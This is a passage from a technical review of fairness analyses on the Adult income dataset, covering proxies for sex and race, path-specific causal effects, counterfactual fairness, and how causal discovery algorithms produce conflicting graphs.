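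Weerts and colleagues draw a related distinction in law. "Husband" and "Wife" are defined by sex, so a person of the other sex in the same position would have a different label. They argue that European courts would almost certainly treat such labels as inextricably linked to sex. Using them to a person's disadvantage could count as direct discrimination, which an organisation generally cannot justify by showing that the labels are useful. Using a column that is only statistically associated with sex usually falls under indirect discrimination, which the law allows an organisation to justify.

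Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. A program learns a correction from the other columns and adds it to the proxy, so that no range of the adjusted values is strongly associated with a particular group. One test adjusted the education column in ACSIncome data from California. People whose race is recorded as "some other race" made up 29% of those without a high-school diploma but about 12% of the whole sample. Deleting education lowered the AUC for income from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment reduced the group's largest share in any range from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the benefit of having the column. But the method adjusts only one column at a time, so a classifier could still identify the group by combining the adjusted column with others.

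The protected attributes may also carry information that the other columns lack. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, fitted Bayesian networks to ten overlapping portions of Adult. In every portion, income still depended on at least one of sex, race and age once the other columns were known. Age alone could explain this, but the result was the same for the larger KDD Census-Income dataset, where they used only two protected attributes.

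Whether a prediction should use differences in hours or occupation depends partly on what produced them. If employers keep women out of well-paid jobs, the occupation column carries that unfairness into the prediction. If the column carries no such unfairness, deleting it discards a legitimate difference. One can also argue that work and family roles are part of what sex means socially, in which case they can't be cleanly separated from sex.

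### How experiments code sex and race

All these measurements depend on how the file records the attributes and how researchers regroup them. According to Weerts and colleagues, the survey question behind Adult's two values for sex was worded to capture biological sex, not gender. Researchers therefore cannot use the file to study how a program treats transgender or non-binary people. Having only two values also makes recording errors easy to simulate. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tests methods on Adult after switching the recorded sex of 20% of the people in the training data.

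Most studies split race into White and non-white, but the 2026 study above uses White (about 85%), Black (about 10%) and Other (about 5%).

Merging the non-white groups hides differences in their proxies. Weerts and colleagues' counts imply that about 91% of the Black people in Adult are listed as coming from the United States, compared with about 28% of the Asian or Pacific Islander group. Country of origin is a strong proxy for being Asian but does little to identify most Black people. Sharma's test flags nine countries for the Asian or Pacific Islander group, including the Philippines, where 95% of the 295 people belong to it. Deleting race and country of origin could hide who is Asian or Pacific Islander quite well but barely hide who is Black, and a single "non-white" figure would not show this difference.

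Checking sex and race separately can also miss a disparity. Suppose four groups are the same size, and a program predicts high incomes for 30% of White men, 10% of White women, 10% of non-White men and 30% of non-White women. The rate is 20% for men, women, White people and non-White people, so the program satisfies demographic parity by sex and by race, even though the rate for some combinations of sex and race is three times the rate for others. Le Quy and colleagues suggest that making predictions fair by sex could also make them fair by race, because their network links the two. The example shows that predictions could be fair by both and still be unfair to people of a particular sex and race.

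Combining sex and race without merging categories produces very small groups. The two smallest race categories, American Indian or Eskimo and "Other", each make up about 1% of Adult. If a third of each group are women, as in the whole file, there are about 160 women in the first and 130 in the second. If 11% of them have high incomes, the standard test set contains about six high-earning women from the first group and five from the second. One changed prediction would then move the share of these high earners correctly identified by about 17 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second.

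Agarwal and colleagues avoided such small numbers by combining sex with only two race categories, White and non-white, which gives four larger groups. This makes the estimates steadier, but it puts Black, Asian and American Indian women in a single "non-white women" group, where opposite disparities could cancel out.

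## Estimates of how sex affects income along chosen paths

A researcher who accepts a causal graph for Adult can try to divide the 19-point gap between men and women among the paths from sex to income. Two studies from 2017 and 2018 did this, and later researchers have reused their graphs.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of sex on income compares the share of people who would have high incomes if everyone were male with the share if everyone were female. With S for sex and Y = 1 for an income above $50,000, it is

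P(Y = 1 | do(S = male)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S = female))

where "do" marks a hypothetical intervention that sets everyone's sex and leaves all other mechanisms as they are. If nothing in the graph causes sex, and no hidden factor affects both sex and income, the total effect equals the raw gap.

Suppose that sex affects income directly and through hours of work, and in no other way. The table gives invented rates.

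| Invented example | Work long hours | High income among those with short hours | High income among those with long hours | High income overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Men | 50% | 15% | 50% | 32.5% |

The total effect is 22.5 percentage points. To calculate the direct effect, a researcher gives women the men's income rates but leaves their hours alone:

P(Y(male, H(female)) = 1) − P(Y(female, H(female)) = 1)

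Here Y(male, H(female)) is the income that a person would have as a man who works the hours that the same person would work as a woman. The first term is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%, so the direct effect is 12 points. For the indirect effect, the researcher gives women the men's hours but keeps the women's income rates:

P(Y(female, H(male)) = 1) − P(Y(female, H(female)) = 1)

The first term is now 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, which gives an indirect effect of 7.5 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 19.5 points, 3 points less than the total effect of 22.5, because long hours raise a man's chance of a high income by 35 points and a woman's by 25. Some researchers avoid this gap by defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which here is 10.5 points.

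With more mediators, the same approach works for any chosen set of paths. A path-specific effect is

P(Y = 1 | do(S = male along the chosen paths, female along the others)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S = female))

Data cannot identify every such effect, even when the causal graph is correct. Suppose a researcher objects to the path sex → education → occupation → income but accepts sex → education → income. To separate the two paths, the researcher would need to use two values of the same person's education, the one it would have had for a man when it affects occupation and the one it would have had for a woman when it directly affects income. No dataset records both values for anyone. Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness.

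### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns a program's predictions for individuals. The prediction for each person must stay the same had the person's sex been different. For a woman whose other columns have the values x, the requirement is

P(Ŷ(male) = 1 | X = x, S = female) = P(Ŷ(female) = 1 | X = x, S = female)

To check a program for counterfactual fairness, a researcher infers a person's unrecorded background factors from their record, changes the person's sex, and recalculates the other columns and the prediction. Suppose weekly hours equal 35, plus 8 for men, plus a personal factor U. A woman who works 45 hours has U = 10, so as a man she would have worked 53. A program that predicts a high income for anyone working more than 50 hours would change its prediction for her and is unfair by this criterion, while a program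 that used only U would be fair.

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if no other column causes sex and no hidden factor affects both sex and the other columns. Under any causal model that meets these conditions, a program that predicted every income in Adult correctly would be counterfactually unfair, because the share of people predicted to have high incomes would differ by 19 percentage points between men and women.

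### The 2017 estimate of direct and indirect discrimination

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, estimated path-specific effects using 11 of Adult's columns. They built their causal graph with the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence. To keep the computation manageable, they reduced every column to two values. They also fixed a rough order in time, with sex, age, race and native country first, then education and marital status, then the other columns.

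They treated marital status as the only column with an unjustifiable influence on income. They counted any path from sex to income through marital status as indirect discrimination, and the direct arrow from sex to income as direct discrimination. They claimed discrimination only if an effect exceeded 0.05, a threshold they attribute to British legislation from 1975.

The direct effect was 0.025 and the effect through marital status was 0.175. Only the second is above the limit of 0.05, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the data contain no direct discrimination but significant indirect discrimination against women. "Significant" here means above that limit, not statistically significant.

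The larger figure means that the share of women with high incomes would rise by 17.5 percentage points, from about 11% to 28.5%, if their marital status and everything that follows from it had the same pattern as men's. A simpler calculation, which gives women the men's marriage rate, produces a similar rise of about 20 points. Both calculations use the few married women in the file to estimate what other women would earn if married, so both results are too large if those wives are unusually high earners.

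The direct effect covers any effect of sex on income that does not pass through the recorded columns. This could include unequal pay, but also differences that the columns miss. If hours are recorded with only two values, for example, someone working 60 hours a week may fall into the same category as someone working 45, and any effect of that difference on income would then count as direct.

Zhang and colleagues report that Adult has 65,123 records, but it has 48,842. The difference of 16,281 is exactly the size of the test set, which suggests that they added the test set to a file that already contained it. If so, half of the rows belonged to people who appeared twice. Because the test set is a random sample, this should barely change the estimated effects, but it would make them look more precise than they are. It could also put the same person in both the training and test data.

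The study then changed the probabilities of a high income as little as possible while bringing both effects below the limit of 0.05. In the modified data, the direct effect was 0.013 and the effect through marital status was 0.049, just under the limit. A decision tree trained on modified data kept both effects below the limit in its predictions for people outside the training data, with an accuracy of 80.6%. An earlier method, which alters the other columns so that they no longer reveal sex, left an effect through marital status of 0.168.

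### The 2018 estimate with hidden causes

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, imagined a bank that predicts people's incomes to decide whom to offer loans. They objected to the same two routes, the direct arrow from sex to income and the paths through marital status, but drew a different graph. In their graph, sex can affect marital status, education, three job columns (occupation, hours and type of employer) and income. Marital status can affect education, the job columns and income. Age and nationality are background variables.

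The graph also contains two unobserved causes. One affects both marital status and income. Good health, for instance, might make a person more likely to marry and to earn well. The other affects both education and the job columns.

The hidden cause of marital status and income prevents anyone from estimating the two objectionable routes separately, because the data cannot show how much of the association between marriage and income is causal. But the effect of both routes together can still be calculated. Let a be the sex that acts along these routes and a′ the sex that acts along all the others. The probability of a high income is then

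Σ P(Y = 1 | a, m, l, r, c) × P(r | a′, m, l, c) × P(l | a′, m, c) × P(m | a, c) × P(c)

where m is marital status, l education, r the job columns and c the background variables, and the sum covers all their values. The term for r is itself a product of three terms, one for each job column.

With a set to male and a′ to female, the calculation works from right to left. It starts with a person's age and nationality and assigns a marital status at men's rates. It then assigns education and a job at the rates for women with that marital status. Finally, it applies the income rate of men with all these values. A second calculation sets both a and a′ to female. The effect is the ratio of the odds from the two calculations.

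Nabi and Shpitser used logistic regression for income and linear regression for the other columns. The odds ratio then simplifies to a formula that begins

exp(direct coefficient + sex's effect on marital status × marital status's effect on income + …)

and continues with similar products for the longer paths through education and work. With an invented direct coefficient of 0.1 and effects of 0.5 and 1.6, the part shown would give exp(0.1 + 0.8), or about 2.5.

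The result for Adult was an odds ratio of 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would be more than three times as high if her marital status and the direct effect of her sex were what they would have been for a man.

The researchers then trained a second model whose odds ratio had to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Predicting a low income for everyone is more accurate, at 76%, and sex has no effect on that prediction.

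Much of this loss probably comes from how the constrained model treats new people. Nabi and Shpitser argue that a new person's record comes from an unfair world, so the model cannot use the recorded marital status, education and job as they are. It uses only sex, age and nationality, and averages over the rest. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) keeps more of the information by correcting these values for each woman instead of averaging over them. With the same columns, its ordinary model was 82.9% accurate, and its corrected predictions ranged from 76.4% to 82.8%, depending on how long the model had trained.

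### The dispute over effects that cannot be identified

The two teams disagree about what to do when they cannot calculate a path-specific effect. Zhang and colleagues reason that the owner of a dataset may want to remove discrimination even if they cannot measure it. They therefore delete arrows into income until no recanting witness remains, then apply their usual correction to the smaller graph.

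Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". If the original graph represents what a researcher believes about the world, they argue, a guarantee that holds only in an altered graph does not apply to real people. They suggest three alternatives:

- measure the hidden cause, or find good stand-ins for it;
- control a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be identified, provided that all the paths work in the same direction, so that their effects cannot cancel out;
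- calculate upper and lower bounds for the effect.

Their objection is sound with respect to measurement, since deleting an arrow does not show how much influence passed along it. The deletion has some merit as a precaution, because the new income labels no longer depend on the disconnected columns and a classifier trained on those labels is less likely to use them. But it also discards any legitimate information in the columns, and nobody can check how much discrimination remains.

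The 2017 figures for Adult did not need this repair, because the graph used to calculate them has no recanting witness for either effect. But that graph leaves out hidden causes. In the 2018 graph, which includes them, neither the direct effect of 0.025 nor the marital-status effect of 0.175 can be identified on its own. The claim that Adult shows indirect but not direct discrimination therefore depends on assuming that nothing unrecorded affects both marriage and income.

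### The estimates beside the raw gap

The 2017 study reports differences and the 2018 study reports an odds ratio, but both can be roughly converted to a common scale by starting from the 11% of women who have high incomes.

| Comparison | Women's rate would become | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap (men's actual rate) | 30% | 19 points | 3.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct effect | 13.5% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
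| Zhang and colleagues, through marital status | 28.5% | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| Nabi and Shpitser, both together | about 28% | about 17 | 3.16 |

The last row is the least certain because its odds ratio compares people of the same age and nationality, and such a ratio is usually larger than the ratio for the whole population.

Both studies attribute nearly the whole gap to the paths they consider unfair. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because they used data on the same people and both attribute to marital status any effect that passes from it through later variables in the graph. In the 2018 graph, those variables include education, although most people finish school before they marry.

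A different causal graph can reverse the conclusion. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) present software that calculates such effects and uses a language model to explain them to non-experts. In one example, they treated education as a confounder of sex and income, and hours worked as a mediator. The raw gap was about 19 points, of which about 16 were a direct effect of sex. In another, they treated relationship and native country as confounders, and hours worked and occupation as mediators. The total effect of sex was 0.5 points out of a raw gap of 17.4. They classified the other 97% of the gap as spurious, meaning not caused by sex, and concluded that there was "no substantial discrimination".

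That second graph is hard to defend, because being a husband or wife is not a cause of a person's sex. The calculation is also fragile. To adjust for a confounder Z, the software compares women and men who have the same value of it:

total effect = Σ [P(Y | female, z) − P(Y | male, z)] × P(z)

Husbands and wives make up 45% of the original file, so nearly half of the estimate would depend on the incomes of the four people recorded as female husbands or male wives.

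The contrast with the 2017 study still shows how the order of variables in the graph affects the interpretation. Relationship and marital status record much of the same information. This information accounts for 17.5 points of indirect discrimination when it is placed after sex in the graph, and 16.8 points of spurious association when it is placed before sex.

### Why calling a path unfair is a moral judgment

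Even a correct graph would not show which paths are unfair. The effect through marital status could be 17.5 points under either of two explanations. If employers pay married men more because they regard them as breadwinners, most people would call that unfair. If married men earn more because couples agree that the husband will work longer hours while the wife looks after the children, some people would call the gap the result of a private choice, and others would object to the expectations that shaped the choice.

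Nabi and Shpitser acknowledge this and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". They note that a strength test may be a reasonable requirement for construction work but not for accounting, so the same path from sex to a test result to a hiring decision can be fair in one job and unfair in another. In Adult, the domain is unclear because the income label is not a decision by an employer or a bank, and it can include money unrelated to a job.

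Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, distinguish uncertainty about hidden causes or arrows in the causal graph from disagreement about whether a mediator such as education or occupation is a legitimate reason for a difference in pay or a sign of accumulated disadvantage. Better data may settle whether marriage affects income, but cannot resolve the disagreement about mediators.

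The 2017 rule counts sex → marital status → hours → income as discrimination but treats sex → hours → income as explainable. Someone who thinks that longer hours justify higher pay would accept both paths and object only to sex → marital status → income. But marital status would then be a recanting witness, because the calculation would have to use a man's value for its effect on income and a woman's value for its effect on hours. The effect that this person considers unfair would therefore not be identifiable from the data.

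The limit of 0.05 is also a judgment. In a dataset this large, a direct effect of 0.025 is probably not due to chance, and a researcher using a limit of 0.02 would have reported direct discrimination from the same estimate.

### How assumed graphs pass from paper to paper

Testing a causal fairness method requires a causal graph, and reusing a published one is easier than defending a new one. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* left out race, capital gains and capital losses to use the same columns as Nabi and Shpitser, even though the capital columns would have raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.7%. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023), which examines race instead of sex, adopts an earlier paper's causal model of Adult "as the ground truth".

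Papers that reuse a causal graph can also repeat mistakes from earlier work. *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (2023) takes its graph from existing literature and describes Adult as having 65,123 samples and 11 variables, the same unusual figures as in the 2017 study. It also reverses the income shares, stating that 75% of people earn more than $50,000.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, February 2026) proposes a method for researchers who do not know the full causal graph. The method needs only a graph of groups of columns. For example, marital status and relationship are in one group. But to measure how unfair the resulting predictions are on Adult, Chikahara uses the detailed graph from 2017, while stating that the true graph is unknown.

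On this measure, the new method scored 0.014 and its closest competitors 0.015, where 0 is perfectly fair. The scores varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the difference is negligible. A model called "Oracle", which uses only columns that sex and race do not affect according to the 2017 graph, scored exactly 0. That score follows from the graph, so it is not evidence that the predictions would be fair in reality.

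Adult has no verified graph, so Zanna and Sano (2025) created artificial data for *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*. They kept Adult's 15 columns and drew arrows based partly on the 2018 study. They then added direct arrows from sex and race to income, a hidden cause of education, hours and capital gains, and random errors. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm can find arrows, because the right answer is known. But because the researchers added the arrow from sex to income themselves, an algorithm's success in finding it is no evidence that the arrow exists in the real data.

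Sharing a graph, like sharing a dataset, makes methods easier to compare. For example, *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) compares its method with an older one, fairadapt, using a graph of Adult from a paper by Plečko and others. The two methods produced similar predictions. This suggests that the new method works as intended, but it cannot show whether the graph is correct.

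*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) instead infers many graphs from resampled versions of Adult. When the researchers required age, sex, race and native country to come before all the other columns, they found unfairness against women with high confidence. This result still depends on that ordering, though not on a single borrowed graph.

### Counterfactuals without a full graph

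De Lara and colleagues avoid drawing a full graph by matching women's records with men's. Their method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. For n women with records x and m men with records x′, it chooses matching weights π that minimise

Σ ‖x_i − x′_j‖² × π(i, j)

where the weights for each woman add up to 1/n and those for each man to 1/m. The men matched with a woman serve as her counterfactual versions.

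With a single column, this amounts to matching people by rank. If three women work 20, 35 and 40 hours and three men work 38, 42 and 50, the method matches the woman who works 35 hours with the man who works 42. With several columns, it takes all of them into account together. In an example with body measurements, the method turned a man of 190 cm and 80 kg into a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. Changing only the recorded sex would have produced a woman of 190 cm and 80 kg, which is a very unusual combination.

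The method relies on two assumptions instead of the graph. The first is that no other column causes sex and no hidden factor affects both sex and the other columns, so that women, had they been men, would as a group have had the same records as the actual men. The second is that the closest match is the right counterfactual for each individual, which researchers cannot confirm from the data. The result also depends on how the researcher scales the columns, for example on how many years' difference in age counts as much as a difference in occupation.

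De Lara and colleagues prove that their matches agree with the counterfactuals of some causal models, including those in which every effect is linear and additive. They also give a simple model in which the two differ. The proof requires continuous data, so it does not apply to Adult, where most columns are categorical.

In one experiment on Adult, researchers trained a logistic regression with a penalty for giving different predictions to matched men and women. Increasing the penalty made the predictions fairer by their counterfactual measure and by demographic parity, but less accurate. An older method designed for demographic parity achieved the same parity with a smaller loss of accuracy but did worse on the counterfactual measure. On data about law students, for which they had a plausible causal model, training with matched pairs also reduced unfairness according to that model. They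 had no such model to check the results on Adult.

Transport also cannot replace path-specific effects, because it changes all of a woman's columns together. A researcher cannot use it to accept differences in education while objecting to differences in marital status. De Lara and colleagues also prove that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some matching rule. A company could abuse this by training its classifier first and then searching for such a rule, so they argue that anyone using the method must be able to justify how they matched people.

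## What causal discovery algorithms find in Adult

Researchers can also try to infer a causal graph from the data instead of borrowing one. Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph from which columns are associated and which associations disappear among people who are alike in other respects. Automation is attractive because even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, as *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* notes, and Adult has 15 columns. But different algorithms have produced very different graphs of Adult, and some of the arrows are plainly wrong.

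### Why different arrows can fit the same data

Suppose that 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men work long hours. For both sexes, 40% of those who work long hours have high incomes, compared with 10% of those who don't. Then 16% of the women and 25% of the men have high incomes. These figures fit the graph sex → hours → income.

The same counts fit sex ← hours → income equally well. In this version, 70 of the 200 people are first assigned long hours. Men make up 50 of those 70 and 50 of the other 130, and incomes depend on hours as before. Every combination of sex, hours and income then has the same count as in the original description. A third graph, sex ← hours ← income, also reproduces the counts exactly. In all three graphs, sex and income are associated overall but independent among people with the same hours. Statisticians call such graphs equivalent, and no amount of data on these three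 variables can distinguish them without further assumptions.

The data can rule out sex → hours ← income, where hours is a collider, because men and women would then have high incomes at the same rate, and in Adult they don't. Many algorithms rely on colliders to decide which way arrows point because colliders leave a distinctive pattern of independence.

The choice among the equivalent graphs matters for fairness because changing a person's sex would change their income only in the first graph. A researcher would choose that graph because people have a sex before they have a job, but this knowledge comes from outside the data.

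### How PC, GES and FCI work

Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, review algorithms of this kind. PC, one of the oldest, takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. As Binkytė and colleagues describe in their supplement, it begins with every column connected to every other. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Connect every pair of columns with an undirected line.
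2. Remove the line between two columns if they are independent, either overall or among people with the same values in one or more neighbouring columns.
3. Find pairs of unconnected columns that both connect to a third. If the pair became independent without holding the third column fixed, point both lines at it, because it must be a collider.
4. Direct any other line for which the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider, and leave the rest undirected.

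PC assumes that the data include every common cause of any two columns. It also assumes that effects never cancel out exactly, because if they did, a cause could look unrelated to its effect.

GES (greedy equivalence search) makes the same assumptions but compares whole graphs by a score. It starts with no arrows, adds whichever connection improves the score most until nothing helps, and then removes connections for as long as that helps. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

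BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters in the model, n the number of rows and L the probability of the data under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. For the 45,222 complete rows of Adult, ln(n) is about 10.7, so an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it increases 2 × ln(L) by more than 10.7. A standard independence test at the 1% level requires an increase of only 6.6. GES can therefore leave out weak connections that PC keeps.

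FCI (fast causal inference) starts like PC but allows for hidden common causes, so its conclusions are weaker. A line with an arrowhead at both ends means something unrecorded affects both columns. A circle at one end means the data do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. A fully directed arrow from X to Y means X affects Y, directly or through other variables, though a hidden cause may also affect both.

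### Three graphs from the same columns

In *Causal Humility*, published in October 2026, Zanna and colleagues ran all three algorithms on the same columns of Adult, then looked for directed paths from sex, race, age and marital status to income.

The PC graph has a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through columns that include marital status, relationship, type of employer and hours. The GES graph has far fewer arrows. It includes the direct arrow from sex to income but no directed path from race to income. FCI fully directed only the path from marital status to income and left the other three attributes unresolved. Zanna and colleagues report that no path from a protected attribute was fully directed in all three graphs, so the marital-status path must be missing or undirected in the GES graph.

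These results are less contradictory than they look. The direct arrow in the PC and GES graphs means only that neither algorithm could explain the association between sex and income with the other columns. Like the direct effect in the 2017 study, it need not reflect unequal pay. FCI's arrow from marital status to income is compatible with Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 graph, in which a hidden cause affects both, because FCI allows one column to cause another even when the two share a hidden cause.

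Zanna and colleagues call their example "illustrative rather than validating". They don't argue that the three graphs are equally believable, and they did not calculate a full causal measure of fairness or examine whether an institution's decisions would depend on the graph. They also warn against treating a missing path as evidence that an influence does not exist. An algorithm may find no path from race to income even if race affects income. Adult has no columns for discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so no algorithm could draw arrows from them.

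They propose recording such disagreements on a "Causal Card", a form that lists the graphs considered, the assumptions behind them and how far the conclusion depends on each. On their card for Adult, they classify the claim that protected attributes affect income as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". This fairly describes the three graphs, but some of the uncertainty arises because the algorithms were not given obvious facts, such as that income cannot affect a person's sex.

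### Effect sizes from almost zero to 0.39

Graphs that differ this much also give different estimates. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) compares five methods on Adult. Three of them obtain arrows by questioning the OpenAI language model GPT-4 about what the columns mean. One asks about every pair of columns, and another asks what each column causes, one column at a time. The third, Zanna and Sano's own, uses statistical associations to decide which pairs to ask about first.

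| Method | Direct arrows | Indirect paths | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.1989 | 0.1872 | 0.3861 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.2066 | 0.0075 | 0.2142 |
| GPT-4, every pair | 3 | 401 | 0.2436 | 0.1457 | 0.3892 |
| GPT-4, column by column | 0 | 11 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 1 | 0 | 0.0077 | 0.0000 | 0.0077 |

The total of the direct and indirect effects of sex, age and race ranges from 0.0001 to 0.3892, and the paper's own method gives 0.0077. The total combines all three attributes, so it is not an estimate of the effect of sex. It is also hard to interpret, because an effect of sex compares two groups while age runs from 17 to 90.

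Zanna and Sano may also have counted part of the income gap between men and women twice. With incomplete rows removed, 31.2% of the men in Adult and 11.4% of the women have high incomes, a gap of about 0.199. PC's single direct arrow has nearly the same effect, 0.1989. If that arrow came from sex, they probably estimated its effect without adjusting for hours, marriage or any other mediator. The direct effect would then already include the whole gap, and adding the indirect effects would count part of it again.

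They also divide each total by the variance of the income label and call the result a "normalized bias contribution". For PC this is 2.07, which is above 1, so it cannot be the share of the variation in income that protected attributes explain. The table is good evidence that discovered graphs of Adult are unstable, but it does not reliably show how much any attribute affects income.

### A test with a known answer

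Zanna and Sano also tested the algorithms on their artificial version of Adult, whose 28 arrows they had chosen themselves. PC drew 33 arrows, of which about 35% were correct, and GES drew 44, of which about 37% were correct. Both missed the direct arrows from sex and race to income. The researchers' language-model method drew 17 arrows, of which 79% were correct. It was the only method to find both direct arrows without adding a false one from age.

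The rules that generated the data make the two arrows in the researchers' formula almost impossible to detect, so this result is not a clear failure of the statistical algorithms. A high income requires a large capital gain. Large gains go almost entirely to people in one occupation, and under the rules only white men can enter it. Once an algorithm takes occupation and capital gains into account, sex and race add almost no information about income.

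A language model could still find them, because it relies on what it has learned about sex, race and income in general. Zanna and Sano also tuned their method in 200 trials per dataset by comparing its graphs with the true one, which nobody could do with real data. Their result shows that background knowledge can recover arrows that the data do not reveal. It gives no reason to think a language model would leave out a familiar arrow that was absent from the real process.

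Their warning about how such graphs may be used is better supported. GES produced a total effect fairly close to the true one, but most of the paths in its graph were false. An auditor who checked only the total effect could not have told that the graph was wrong.

### An audit across hundreds of graphs

Rather than choose one graph, a researcher can test whether a conclusion holds across many. Davi Valério and four colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They used BOSS, a newer algorithm that, like GES, searches for the graph with the best score. The audit of Adult had four steps:

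1. Draw ten random resamples of the 39,073 training rows.
2. Run BOSS on each resample and list every graph equivalent to the result.
3. Fit a set of linear equations to each graph.
4. Use the equations to test the counterfactual fairness of a classifier that does not use the sex column, by counting how many of its predictions change.

The audit was run twice. In the first run, BOSS could point arrows in any direction. In the second, age, sex, race and native country had to come before the other columns in the causal order and could not be connected to one another.

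Without the ordering, the ten resamples gave eight equivalence classes, containing 470 graphs in all. The audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. With the ordering, there were only 16 graphs, and the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were counterfactually unfair to women.

The direction of the arrows connected to sex probably explains the change. If a graph contains marital status → sex, changing a woman's sex does not change her marital status. A classifier that doesn't use the sex column then makes the same prediction and passes the test. If the arrow points the other way, changing her sex also changes her marital status, and the prediction may change with it.

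The ordering did not make the researchers more certain about the graph as a whole. They measured uncertainty by the average over all arrows of

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of graphs that contain the arrow. An arrow in every graph scores 0, one in 90% of the graphs scores 0.47, and one in half of them scores 1. The average rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when they imposed the ordering. For the part of the graph that starts from sex, it rose from 0.65 to 0.76. Valério's group explain that the ordering had excluded arrows that were consistent but unrealistic, and that BOSS was less sure about the plausible ones.

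They also suggest that the data support a restriction if uncertainty falls, but not if it rises. By that rule, the data would count against placing sex before marital status in the causal order. The rule must be unreliable, since getting married cannot change a person's sex at birth.

The published table contains an apparent misprint. It gives 29 distinct equivalence classes for the audit with the ordering, but ten resamples can produce at most ten. The corresponding row for COMPAS also has 29, so somebody may have copied the number from there. The error does not affect the main findings.

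High confidence in this method means that the graphs the researcher allowed give similar results, which can be misleading. An experiment with artificial data analysed the same logistic regression with and without restrictions on the graph. With no restrictions, changing the protected attribute turned an average of 20.5% of the unfavourable predictions into favourable ones, with an interval from 0 to 60%. When the protected attribute had to come first in the graph, the average was 57.9%, with an interval from 50% to 67%. A mistaken restriction, which forbade the arrow that carried most of the effect, gave a wrong average of 0.4% with a narrow interval from 0 to 7%.

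### Fairness advice under equivalent graphs

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used equivalent graphs to test common advice about building fair classifiers. In a ten-column version of Adult, GES left two lines undirected, including the one between gender and occupation, so its result allowed four equivalent graphs. PC's result allowed 32.

The researchers estimated the strength of every arrow, generated artificial data from the different graphs, and searched for pairs of datasets on which the same advice had opposite effects. Deleting the gender column reduced the equal opportunity gap by 13 percentage points on one dataset and increased it by 9 on another. The effects of deleting other columns were just as unpredictable. Deleting hours and marital status widened the gap by 15 points when the arrow ran from gender to occupation, but every deletion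 they tried narrowed it when that arrow was reversed.

These are the largest differences the search could find, not typical ones. The artificial data were also imperfect copies of Adult. Only 46% of the rows generated from the GES graphs passed a test of closeness to the real data, compared with 95% of real rows, and the researchers discarded the generated rows that failed.

It is also doubtful that the direction of the arrow caused the differences. Equivalent graphs can generate the same data, as in the example of sex, hours and income, and the equal opportunity gap depends only on the data and the classifier. The differences must therefore come from the estimated strengths and the simplified equations, such as the one that models hours as a bell curve around a weighted sum of other columns. The study is good evidence that deleting the gender column can help on one dataset and hurt on a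 similar one, but it does not show that fairness depends on which equivalent graph is true.

Monjezi and colleagues defend both directions of the edge between gender and occupation, arguing that occupations may shape how society perceives gender. That may be true of gender as a social idea, but Adult records whether a respondent answered "male" or "female", and a person's occupation rarely affects that answer.

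### Correcting a graph by hand

*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) presents an interactive tool for correcting the discovered graph. The user can add, delete or reverse arrows, and then weaken or delete those that seem unfair. The tool uses the altered graph to generate a new dataset, which the user can download and use to train a classifier.

In their demonstration, the tool ran PC on 3,000 random rows of Adult. PC left seven lines undirected and drew two arrows that the researchers considered mistakes, from marital status to gender and from capital gains to education. They reversed both and directed the undirected lines using their own knowledge. The corrected graph had four paths from gender to income, all indirect. Zanna and colleagues' PC graph has both indirect paths and a direct arrow from gender to income, so PC does not always produce the same result on Adult. The small sample may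 be one reason, because independence tests miss more weak associations with fewer rows.

After each correction, D-BIAS shows whether the BIC has improved, but an improvement is weak evidence that an arrow points the right way. The tool's equations leave out undirected lines, so directing one either way adds a predictor and will usually improve the fit. The BIC also gives no basis for choosing between equivalent graphs.

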